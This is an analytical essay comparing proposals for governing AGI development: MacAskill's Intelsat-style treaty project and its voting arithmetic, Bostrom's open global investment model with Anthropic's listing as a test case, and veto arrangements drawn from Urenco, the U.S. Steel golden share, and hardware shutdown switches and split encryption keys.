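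MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States was willing to give up later influence over Intelsat for early control because the decisions it cared about most, especially the type of satellite, came first, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and the rival Soviet system stayed small. In the following decades, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

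### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar treat Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. It is only one case, and a favourable one, because the United States had the technology to build the system alone. They acknowledge that AGI would have far greater military value than satellite telephony, which would make the United States less willing to share it. Private companies also own nearly all the leading AI systems and chips, whereas governments developed much of the early satellite technology. But the United States relies on allies more now than it did then, particularly Taiwan for chips and the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

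In January 2026 MacAskill developed the idea into a plan, which Forethought published with a draft treaty. He describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. Members would stop training frontier systems outside the project, except for runs it approved.

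Members would receive equity, meaning shares of ownership, in proportion to what they invested.

| Holder | Equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23 | Governments only |

Countries in good standing are those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. The draft treaty entitles them to part of the profits but does not mention votes. Large companies and individuals could buy some of the 23 percent and would receive profits but no votes.

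A simple majority of the votes would decide most questions. The United States would always have that majority, so the other members would have no voting power on these matters, as in 1964. The proposal treats nine kinds of decision as major:

- which company to hire
- the limits on the principles that govern the AI's behaviour
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
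- when to release a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned
- whether to turn away a country or company that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's rules

Two-thirds of the votes would also have to approve a policy on the safety measures required as models become more capable.

The list omits some of the most consequential choices. It does not include the project's budget, although budgets were among Intelsat's fourteen matters. It also leaves out decisions to start or enlarge a training run, or to pause, unless the safety policy covers them. MacAskill wants a single project mainly because it could slow down at dangerous moments, but as drafted, the proposal would let the United States decide by itself whether to do so.

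The draft also leaves open who decides whether a question is major. Intelsat's board had a similar problem because substantive questions needed two-thirds of the votes, while procedural ones needed only a majority of governors. Its chairman ruled on doubtful cases, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule him. If members of an AI project settled such disputes by an ordinary vote, the United States could declare that a deployment was not a major decision and then approve it.

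### Counting two-thirds

The proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders for a major decision. With 52 of 100 votes, the United States would need 14.7 more to reach two-thirds of the votes. But some of the equity carries no votes, and the proposal does not specify whether to count votes as a percentage of all equity or only of voting equity.

Companies normally leave non-voting shares out of the vote count. Counted this way, the 52 points of equity held by Americans become two-thirds of the votes once 22 points held by others have no vote, because 52 is two-thirds of 78. The table shows how easily this could happen.

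| Situation | Equity that votes | American percentage of votes | Further points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all 23 points, and the 10 points for countries in good standing vote | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| Governments buy all 23 points, and the 10 points do not vote | 90 | 57.8 | 8 |
| Companies buy 12 points and governments 11, and the 10 points do not vote | 78 | 66.7 | 0 |
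| Nobody has bought any of the 23 points, and the 10 points vote | 77 | 67.5 | 0 |
| Nobody has bought any of the 23 points, and the 10 points do not vote | 67 | 77.6 | 0 |

The last two rows describe the project's first day. Because the 23 points go on sale in stages, the United States would begin with more than two-thirds of the votes, whether or not the countries in good standing could vote. It would fall below two-thirds once other governments had bought more than one point if those countries could vote, or more than 11 points if they could not.

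Counting votes as a percentage of all equity would cause the opposite problem. If the 10 points carried no votes, the founders would start with 67 votes between them, and a major decision would need 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of a point could block it. Major decisions would therefore need near-unanimity at first, and each medium-sized ally could hold up a deployment. The founders' blocking power would shrink as other governments bought in. A treaty would have to choose between the two methods, and that choice matters more than shifting a few points of equity.

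If the United States already had two-thirds of the votes, only the founders' test would constrain it. Two-thirds of nine is six, so it would need five of the other eight founders. There are 93 combinations of founders that include the United States and at least five others. The United States is critical to all 93, and each of the other founders is critical to 35. On Banzhaf's measure, the United States would have 25 percent of the power and every other founder, including Germany and New Zealand, would have 9.4 percent.

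The founders' test is therefore the most important limit on American power in the voting rules. The draft treaty in the appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. This is probably an oversight, since the proposal's summary includes the test. But if governments adopted the draft as written and counted only voting equity, the United States could initially decide all nine major matters alone, including amendments to the treaty, which would let it rewrite the rules. The allies would have to rely on safeguards outside the voting system, such as switches to shut down data centres and model weights split among the founders.

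The founders' test does little for anyone else. If the Chinese government, which the draft invites to join, bought all 23 points, the nine founders would still have 67 votes. A two-thirds majority would need at most 66.7, so the founders could pass every major decision over China's objection. China could block a major decision only with a founder's help. It would never count towards the founders' test, because the list of founders is fixed.

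### The American majority and the excluded countries

MacAskill proposes an American majority on ordinary matters because he assumes that Washington would not join with less. The United States leads in AI, and without a joint project it would probably dominate the technology anyway, through its companies or a government programme. On this view, the allies should compare their 15 percent of the votes with having none. Under the founders' test, any four of them could stop a deployment. An American majority would also make ordinary decisions quicker.

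MacAskill chose the founding countries for trust and bargaining power. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. He expects a small group to reach agreement sooner, as Intelsat's founding group did. He prefers a coalition of democracies to a UN project because the Security Council could deadlock and authoritarian governments might demand concessions. He thinks a coalition is less likely than a single country to lead to dictatorship, since each member fears the others and would insist on checks.

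MacAskill accepts that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, he argues that it may be the best feasible option if the project needs the United States and the United States would refuse a smaller role. The nine founding countries have roughly 9 percent of the world's population, about twice the share of the United States alone.

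The key assumption is about what Washington would accept, and Intelsat's history gives some reason to doubt it. In 1964 the United States was much further ahead of its allies than it is now, and could have built the system without their technology. It still accepted a treaty that gave its partners 39 percent of the votes. The proposal for AGI would give eight allies 15 percent, even though some of them supply exports that American AI companies depend on. Other governments could buy up to 23 points more, but the eight allies' own share looks like a low opening offer. If they negotiated as a bloc, as the Europeans did over Intelsat, they could reasonably ask for more.

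I would not expect the 1964 figures to transfer directly to AGI. In the 1960s the United States was giving away influence over telephone calls, and it wanted an international system partly as propaganda against the Soviet Union. A government that expected AGI to decide its military position would care far more about each vote. The comparison shows only that a dominant country has sometimes settled for less control than it could have taken.

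MacAskill's draft is an interim treaty, like the 1964 agreement, and promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. The Europeans could accept a delay in the 1960s because they expected to catch up. A country that led the development of AGI might instead grow stronger every year, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede that it would then be less willing to give up influence later. The draft also sets a deadline for the permanent terms but no principles for them, whereas the 1964 agreement had both. Allies who wanted a smaller American share would do better to write it into the first treaty.

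Intelsat's 40 percent cap is one model. Suppose it applied on the project's first day, when only the nine founders could vote, and the eight allies had equal stakes. The American share of the votes would drop from 77.6 to 40 percent, and each ally's would rise from 2.8 to 7.5 percent. The United States would need two allies for a simple majority and four for two-thirds. But the eight allies together would have 60 percent and could outvote the United States on ordinary matters, and Washington would surely refuse that. Copying the rest of Intelsat's rules would not help, because they let all but three governors pass a substantive decision whatever their votes, so any six allies on a board of nine could overrule the United States. If the treaty left out that rule and required two-thirds of the votes for every decision, the United States could still block any motion by itself but could no longer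 pass one. Decisions on everything from budgets to hiring would be slower.

MacAskill himself worries that a joint project would be bureaucratic and concentrate power, and that nobody has governed a technology this way before. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems will speed up AI research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make the systems do what people intend. Both would weaken the case for putting all frontier development in one project.

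For most governments, the immediate obstacle would be the price of a seat on the project's board, which would include only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1 percent of that is $10 billion. A seat on Intelsat's committee cost $3 million in 1964, or about $30 million in today's money. If the eight allies divided their 15 points in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well short of 1 percent and have no seat on the board, though it would have one of the nine votes in the founders' test.

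Intelsat's regional groups would be a simple remedy. Five West African governments with tiny stakes could share a governor, who would see the board's papers and speak before it voted. This would not give them power on Banzhaf's measure unless the voting rules also changed. Their citizens could also buy equity in the project, if they could afford it, but under the draft that equity would carry a share of the profits and no vote.

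## Shares open to buyers in every country

Bostrom's model of open global investment builds on the fact that a listed company can sell shares to almost anyone, whereas governments join a treaty project one at a time. Ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The host state would regulate the companies without owning them. He presents it as a practical arrangement for the years before superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and leaves open what should replace it.

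### How the model works

Bostrom's model could have one leading company or several, and he does not choose between them. Several companies would compete, which usually brings faster progress and better value for customers. A single company could pause development to work on safety without losing a race, but the host government would have to create that monopoly. The government could license only one developer, restrict rivals' access to chips, or waive antitrust law so that the favoured company could buy its competitors.

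His most detailed example is a single American company listed on a stock exchange. It would sell shares to individuals, pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. Rival powers could also buy shares, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent.

Such a cap would be hard to enforce. Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong* reports that the family office of a Chinese technology founder ordered Anthropic shares through a trust in the British Virgin Islands while several banks were refusing Chinese orders. Other investors considered swaps, contracts that pay out the change in a share's price but give the holder neither the share nor its vote. A cap on votes would therefore be easier to enforce than a cap on profits.

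Anyone could buy shares that carry one vote each. Shares with more votes might be open only to citizens of states that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some reserved for founders. Suppose the company has 100 shares, China's government and citizens own 20 one-vote shares, and investors from states inside the framework own 80 ten-vote shares. China would earn 20 percent of the profits and cast 2.4 percent of the votes (20 of 820). If it accepted the rules and exchanged its shares for ten-vote shares, it would cast 20 percent. This would give China a reason to accept the rules, but a weak one if its government expects the other 80 percent to vote together. A state could also buy ten-vote shares and then break the rules, so the charter would have to convert those shares back into one-vote shares.

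The host government would keep its power to regulate. It could block a product, vet technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met a safety standard. The company would strengthen its board, which might meet more often and have its own resources for internal oversight.

Bostrom also considers developers that would rather stay private, since listing exposes a company to activist investors and forces it to disclose information that competitors can use. The public could instead buy shares in a listed fund that owns a large part of such a developer. A company that found American listing rules too burdensome could list in London or Singapore.

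### Three reasons for using shares

Bostrom's first reason is that property law already works. Courts have long protected shareholders, and he thinks this protection may prove more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. The AISafety.info explainer *open global investment comparisons and critique* also estimates that his model would take months to set up and an international project years, though many of the estimates in its comparison are the site's own judgments.

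He also expects wide ownership to change how powerful people behave. A senator or a foreign businessman with a large holding would lose money if the government seized the company. Rival states could share in the profits and votes of the leading project, which might make them less desperate to overtake it. Bostrom concedes that this would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects. Washington might refuse to sell them the most capable systems for military reasons, and dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared for its security. He thinks shares could persuade them only in unusual circumstances, for example if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race would risk everyone's survival.

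Third, the model is close to what exists. Alphabet and Meta were already listed when he wrote, and the heads of AI companies would presumably prefer new shareholders to nationalisation. Governments would not need to provide the money either. A state that could not afford the roughly $10 billion needed for a board seat in MacAskill's project could buy $10 million of shares, although they would give it almost no influence.

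This last reason is the most persuasive, but it also limits what the model can achieve. The version with several companies differs little from present arrangements, so it would leave most of their problems in place. Bostrom partly accepts this. He values the model as much for its use as an argument against nationalisation as for any reform it would bring.

### Protection against seizure

Foreigners will pay less for shares that the US government might expropriate, or seize from their owners. An AGI company would be a tempting target because of its profits and military importance. It would have few employees to defend it, and voters might blame it for lost jobs. Bostrom contrasts such a company with defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts.

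A government can also take much of a company's value without seizing it, by imposing a punitive tax, forcing foreign owners to sell, or using the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices. In the full version of the model, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell. Officials would repeat the promise periodically, and ideally Congress and treaties would make it binding.

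The company would add its own barriers. It could place some intellectual property in foreign holding companies, as oil and mining firms do in countries with weak courts. It could also spread its data centres and copies of its models' weights across several countries. The American government could then take only part of the business, and other governments could seize the facilities on their own soil if Washington broke its word. Several states might also hold keys that together could shut down the data centres.

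Critics doubt that the United States can make any credible promise. The AISafety.info explainer relays Bostrom's reply that investors still buy American bonds in large quantities, which suggests they trust the country's financial commitments. This is weak evidence that it would keep a promise about AGI, because a government that defaulted on its bonds would make its own borrowing more expensive, whereas a government that seized the leading AI company might expect to gain power. A president's pledge also does not bind later presidents.

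AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a ruling of 27 August 2026 in which a federal court in California found that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. So courts can protect a developer from the executive branch, at least over a designation. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. But if Congress passed a law to take over a developer, judges would probably argue more about the price than about the seizure, and nobody knows how to value a company on the eve of AGI.

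Unlike the legal barriers, the physical ones make theft easier, because every additional country that stores a model's weights gives thieves another target. Bostrom would therefore disperse data centres only as far as security allows. He also wants the host government to be able to halt dangerous development, but American marshals cannot switch off a data centre that they cannot seize. Each step that reassures foreign shareholders therefore weakens the regulator that his proposal relies on for safety.

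### The inequality comparison

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to argue that open investment would be fairer than a nationalised American project. The calculation ranks everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest, then plots the percentage of the asset owned by the bottom 10 percent, the bottom 20 percent, and so on. Equal ownership gives a straight diagonal line, and the more unequal the ownership, the further the line falls below that diagonal. The coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the line. It is 0 under perfect equality and close to 1 if one person owns everything.

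If all Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the worldwide Gini coefficient for ownership of the project would be about 0.96. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rise in a straight line to 100 percent. The area under the curve would be half of 0.042, or 0.021, and the coefficient is one minus twice that area.

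No standard database covers share ownership worldwide, so the global figure is a rough estimate. Bostrom starts from a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for all wealth in 2022 and raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. An asset owned equally by 8 to 10 percent of humanity would have a coefficient in that range. On this measure, opening a company to investors everywhere is like widening the American project to about twice as many people.

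That is an improvement, but a treaty could match it. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9 percent of the world's population. If their citizens owned the project equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.91. The plan would give Americans a much larger share than the others, though, which would make the coefficient higher.

The table adds the holdings of the top 1 percent of owners. The last row uses Anthropic's general votes. The seven founders cast about 61 percent of these, and the rest are assumed to be distributed like share ownership worldwide.

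| What people own | Gini coefficient | Held by the top 1 percent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A project owned equally by all Americans | 0.96 | 24 |
| A project owned equally by citizens of the nine founding countries | 0.91 | 11 |
| Shares, on Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 | About 50 or more |
| Votes, with founders casting 61 percent | 0.96–0.97 | About 80 or more |

The ranking depends on which part of the distribution matters most. Under American ownership, the most that 1 percent of humanity could hold is 24 percent of the project (1 divided by 4.2, the percentage of humanity that is American). The richest 1 percent already own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger part of its shares. Open investment therefore brings in more owners but puts more of the company in the hands of the very rich. Someone who fears an oligarchy could reasonably prefer American ownership, despite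 its worse coefficient.

The estimate for shares may also be too low. In the United States the top 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares but only about 35 percent of wealth. If the ratio between these two percentages were the same worldwide, the top 1 percent would own nearly three-quarters of listed shares, and the coefficient would probably be above 0.92.

The comparison is weaker still for votes. Bostrom claims that his model has an advantage in influence as well as in financial gains, but his figure measures ownership. If founders cast 61 percent of the votes, all other shareholders are left with only 39 percent, and the coefficient rises to at least that of the American project. His model loses its advantage on votes once a handful of insiders cast between 48 and 58 percent of them, depending on which end of his range is right.

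Most savers also leave their voting to somebody else. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives, but savers mostly choose an index fund because it is cheap, not for its manager's views.

People with no savings would get nothing directly from open investment. The national project would give Americans equal stakes for free, so poor Americans would be better off under it, but people without savings elsewhere would still get nothing directly. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot. At the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was valued at about $1.1 trillion, or roughly $136 for every person alive. A country of 100 million people would need $13.6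 billion to buy a stake in proportion to its population, which is far more than most poor governments could afford.

He adds that taxes would spread the gains further because governments would spend the revenue on services. This is true, but by his own account the country where a company is incorporated collects most of the tax on its profits, so most of the revenue would go to Americans.

Bostrom also asks whether the division of shares would matter if AGI made humanity extremely rich, since someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by giving away 0.1 percent of them. He answers that such riches may never come, that people also care about having more than others, and that a visible stake would reassure nervous governments in the meantime. If the riches did come, however, control of the company would matter much more than dividends, and his model shares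 control less widely than profits.

### Objections to control by purchase

Being rich does not qualify anyone to direct a dangerous technology, and a buyer of voting shares need not know anything about AI or care what happens to other people. Bostrom replies that he wants non-profit organisations with a duty to all of humanity to hold a significant portion of the stock, and that shareholders would not have the last word because an elected government would regulate them. This answers the objection for Americans, but a Brazilian would still depend on foreign shareholders and on a regulator she did not elect.

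Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for work that made a catastrophe more likely. According to the AISafety.info explainer, Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people retroactively for responding to the incentives they faced, and that moral criticism is a better tool. Governments could raise taxes on the largest fortunes, provided that the rates stayed well below 100 percent. This answers the worry about past conduct, but Dai's point also concerns the future, because investors who expect the world to protect their gains have more reason to fund the next risky project.

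Another objection is that shareholders want profit and will press a company to release systems too early. Bostrom expects AGI to affect its owners in so many other ways that they would care about more than dividends. A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy, for example, would lose more from a collapse than it gained from one company's early release. American law also lets directors consider other aims, and a public benefit corporation's charter gives them more freedom to do so. But Bostrom admits that if several companies compete, one that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to another.

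Anthropic's founders have responded to the same worry by keeping control. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and to "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure makes that promise more credible, but it denies shareholders the influence that open investment was supposed to give them. It is hard to see how a company could do much to protect its caution from investors while also sharing much of its decision-making with them.

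Critics also complain that open investment does little about companies that misuse their AI or AI that escapes control. According to the AISafety.info explainer, Bostrom answers that governments can add rules for most of these dangers, since open investment determines only who owns the companies. He thinks a pause in AI development, however, would need a different proposal.

His paper also relies on a double check, since the company can decline to build a dangerous system and the government can forbid it. A nationalised project would need only the government's approval. The double check is an advantage as long as the company and the government are independent. But Bostrom expects that fast progress would require an unusually close relationship between them, perhaps with officials working inside the company. The two might then agree on a use of AI that harms everyone else, and foreign shareholders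 would be unable to stop it.

### Whether Anthropic's listing moved closer

Anthropic's listing brought the company closer to this model in how it shares profits, but moved it further away in how it shares votes. Until November 2026, ordinary savers could own part of the company only indirectly, through shares in backers such as Amazon and Google. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors. That is less than 2 percent of the company, but anyone with access to the Nasdaq can now buy more.

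The first sale excluded buyers in some countries. Gestión, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that mainland Chinese and Hong Kong institutions could not take part, partly because of American rules on the arms trade. In the Asia-Pacific region, individuals could buy shares in only a few countries, such as Australia and Japan. *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026), in The Business Times, reported that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had set a precedent that summer by shutting out investors from China.

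Chinese investors could buy SpaceX shares once trading began, and they may also have been able to buy Anthropic's. But Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, so anyone who had to wait for trading to begin would have paid 34 percent more than the offering price. Several of the company's suppliers did not have to wait. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Taiwan's TSMC, bought $26 billion of stock in a private placement alongside the offering.

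The founders' special share keeps the votes concentrated. The base offering of about 980 million shares, the largest on record, is about 13 percent of Class A but carries only about 6.5 percent of the general vote. Bostrom had suggested special share classes to reassure founders who feared losing control, so Anthropic's structure does not contradict his model. But he wanted both votes and profits to be widely distributed. In his example, citizens of states that accept safety rules would be offered extra votes, and Anthropic has no class of stock that a state could qualify for in this way.

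KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms. Shareholders would then probably need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would normally still choose most of the board.

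## Veto rights

A veto lets one party stop a decision however the others vote, so a party with few votes, or none, can still have great power over an AI developer. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have a veto over major decisions, but Germany would need three other founding countries to join it to stop a deployment. Those four would be a blocking minority, a group with too few votes to pass a decision but enough to stop one.

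A duty to consult is weaker than a veto. A developer with a duty to consult Kenya before releasing a model would have to show Kenyan officials its plans and hear their objections, but could then release the model anyway. Consultation still gives the government advance warning, so that it can prepare its own rules or threaten to close its market.

### Which outcome a veto protects

The effect of a veto depends on what needs consent. If each of nine governments can refuse a training run, the run does not start until all nine agree. But if a halt needs the consent of all nine, the run continues by default, and one government can keep it going against the wishes of the other eight.

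The table shows what happens when a single party refuses consent.

| Decision | Going ahead needs everyone's consent | Stopping needs everyone's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The run does not start | The run continues to its planned end |
| Release | The model stays inside the developer | The model stays on sale |
| Shutdown | The data centre turns off | The data centre stays on |

A rule that all major decisions need unanimous consent would let a cautious government block a release, but it would also let a reckless one block a pause. Negotiators could avoid this by making consent expire. If a large training run needed fresh approval every month, a government that wanted to stop it could do so by withholding approval. But an unrelated dispute, over fishing rights for example, could then end a run that had cost billions.

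The better default is the one whose mistakes are easier to undo. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can resume a halted run and lose little except time. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the case for a veto over going ahead is strongest for publication. Shutting down a model already in use is harder to judge, because hospitals and banks may depend on it and a sudden halt could hurt people who had no part in the dispute.

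### Urenco's joint committee

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Its centrifuges can also make material for bombs, so the British, German and Dutch governments behind the company wanted a joint say over who got the technology. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo in 1970. Its text, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each government one representative on a Joint Committee. Each representative has one vote and all decisions must be unanimous, so every government has a veto.

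The committee decides whether equipment, material, information or licences may go outside the three countries. It also settles questions about secrecy and about the safeguards against military use. The companies need its approval for the sites of major installations and for any change in their composition, so one government could not bring in a new partner over the objections of another. The companies must carry out any directives the committee issues on these subjects.

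The committee's list does not include prices, production targets or sales within the three countries. The companies must try to meet every order from customers there, and if they lack the money to expand, they must still meet the order once the customer's side supplies the missing money. One government would therefore find it hard to cut off another's power stations by refusing to cooperate. The most important safety rule is the governments' promise that the companies would never produce weapons-grade uranium. It does not depend on a vote, and only an amendment accepted by all three governments could change it.

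Each government gave up the right to exploit centrifuges commercially on its own, which might have let its partners stall a new research project by doing nothing. The treaty prevents this with time limits. A government with a new research programme must offer it to the joint companies, but if they have not accepted within four months, it can go ahead alone. It must then offer them the results on fair terms and wait up to another four months before using those results itself. The treaty sets no such time limit for exports, so a government cannot export if its partners do not respond.

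A government that thinks another has misread the treaty can demand arbitration, unless one of the others objects on security grounds. The arbitrators decide by majority, and nobody can appeal. They probably could not supply a government's missing vote on an export, because declining to approve one does not obviously break the treaty. After the treaty's first ten years, any government may leave on a year's notice, but the obligations on weapons and secrecy continue until the parties replace them.

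All three governments gave their consent in two later treaties. In 1992 they signed an agreement with the United States that covers Urenco's enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico, according to a later treaty text hosted by the Laka Foundation. They also agreed terms on which Areva, a French nuclear company, could use the centrifuges, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2005). Refusals are harder to trace, because sharing the technology with another country required a treaty but a refusal needs no published document. A company that expects a refusal may also never ask. The treaties show that three vetoes did not prevent Urenco from expanding abroad, but they do not show how often a government got its way by threatening a veto.

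Almelo's most useful feature for AI is the narrow scope of its vetoes. The three governments limited them to the spread of a dangerous technology and left the companies to run the business. A similar treaty for a frontier developer might require unanimous consent to publish the weights, move them to another country or change the owners, and leave pricing and product design to managers. Almelo also rested on each government's right to an equal interest in the companies. The United States has far less reason to accept equal vetoes over a technology in which it leads.

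### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share is a single share, usually held by a government, that carries a veto over listed decisions and little or no claim on profit. The US government took one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion, as Paoli (2025) reports. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January. The Trump administration let it proceed in return for lasting powers over the company. The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot transfer it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

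The charter that the company adopted for the deal, quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, requires the government's written consent for ten kinds of decision. About half of them concern maintaining production, pay and investment.

| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Until |
|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
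| Cut employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Reduce, waive or delay promised investment | No end date |
| Sell steel at more than 15 percent below a market index, averaged over six months | No end date |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | No end date |

The rest of the list covers charter amendments, trade cases, purchases of American competitors, direct aid from the Japanese government and changes to where the company gets its steel and raw materials. On trade cases the charter goes further than a veto, because the company must follow officials' recommendations unless it gets consent to disregard them.

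The charter names Donald Trump, and while he is president the consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. This wording contradicts the White House's explanation, reported by Spotlight PA (2025), that the share belongs to "whoever the president is". In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights. He also used the share's power to appoint one director, choosing David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. A board seat makes the veto more useful because the director can learn of a plan before the company announces it. According to Levy (2025), in *Nippon Steel’s takeover of U.S. Steel is done*, the companies did not release the national security agreement behind the share, so outsiders cannot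 check all of its terms.

The government has used the share at least once, as a threat. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would exercise the golden share, according to Associated Press' *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel’s decision to stop processing steel* (2025). U.S. Steel reversed its decision and said in a statement in The Japan Times (2025) that it had "found a solution". The White House credited "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics (2025).

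The company's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that the president had vetoed anything, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* reports that in June 2026, when a reporter asked whether the government had used the share, Lutnick answered "a little bit". Both accounts could be true if the threat of a veto was enough to make the company give way. The company did give way, so nobody had to settle whether its plan needed consent, which was unclear because the charter makes an exception for temporary idling. A count of formal refusals would miss this episode, the only one in which the share clearly mattered.

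Burritt also says, in Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), that the share has not changed the company's strategy. He has an incentive to say so, since his company benefits from the administration's tariffs and needs its goodwill. According to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), the share also complicated the steelworkers' union's contract talks with U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs.

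Urenco's governments mostly hold vetoes that can block the company from going ahead with something, while the US government's most important vetoes at U.S. Steel can block the company from stopping something. If U.S. Steel and the government disagree about whether to close a plant, it stays open. Similar clauses in an AI developer's charter would make a pause harder. The company would need permission to cut its spending on computing or to idle a data centre, and a government that feared losing a race to China would have a strong reason to refuse. A golden share meant for safety would instead require consent before the company started a training run above a set size or published a model's weights.

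U.S. Steel's charter voids any listed act taken without consent. This works well for a merger or the sale of a plant, because a court can treat the contract as though it never existed. It works badly for physical events that a court cannot undo, such as a furnace going cold or thousands of people downloading a model.

### Vetoes built into equipment

MacAskill and Bostrom have suggested equipment that would enforce a veto without a court. They worry that the United States might take over a joint project once it had created AGI, and that no foreign judge could then stop it.

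Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could turn off the data centres. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could do this alone. A switch would need a secure line from each capital to each site and a device that cut the power or locked the chips. These parts exist, and operators already turn servers off remotely. But the switch would also have to work even if the host government, which would control the building, sent soldiers to cut the line or bypass the device. No data centre is known to have such a switch.

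A switch that shuts chips down only when it receives an order fails if the host cuts the connection. Engineers could instead design chips that run only while they keep receiving signed permissions. Cutting the connection would then turn the chips off, but so would a broken cable or a cyberattack. Some AI chips already check the signatures on their basic software, but none on the market needs continuing permission from several governments to run.

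The plan would also encrypt the model's weights so that six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Engineers would encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key among the founders, using a method that the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The line y = 7 + 3x passes through the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), and each holder gets one of these points. Any two of them determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, and real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no clue to the key. A six-of-nine rule works the same way, with a curve that takes six points to determine.

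A data centre has to decrypt the weights to use the model, because no known method lets chips run a very large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed. Whoever controls the building could then try to copy them. Some recent AI chips decrypt data only inside a protected part of the processor, but researchers with physical access to the machines have broken several protections of this kind, and a host government would always have that access. Forethought includes the idea only "if technically feasible". For now it is feasible for stored copies but not for a model in training or in use.

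Splitting the key would also distribute power differently from the plan's voting rules. The United States could block a major decision with its votes, but six allies could decrypt the weights without it. If four founders lost or destroyed their parts of the key, the other five could never decrypt the weights again.

With the shared shutdown keys that Bostrom suggests, each holder would sign the shutdown order with its own secret key, and the chips would shut down only if the order had enough valid signatures, such as four out of nine. Nobody would need to bring the keys together, so there would be no complete key to steal.

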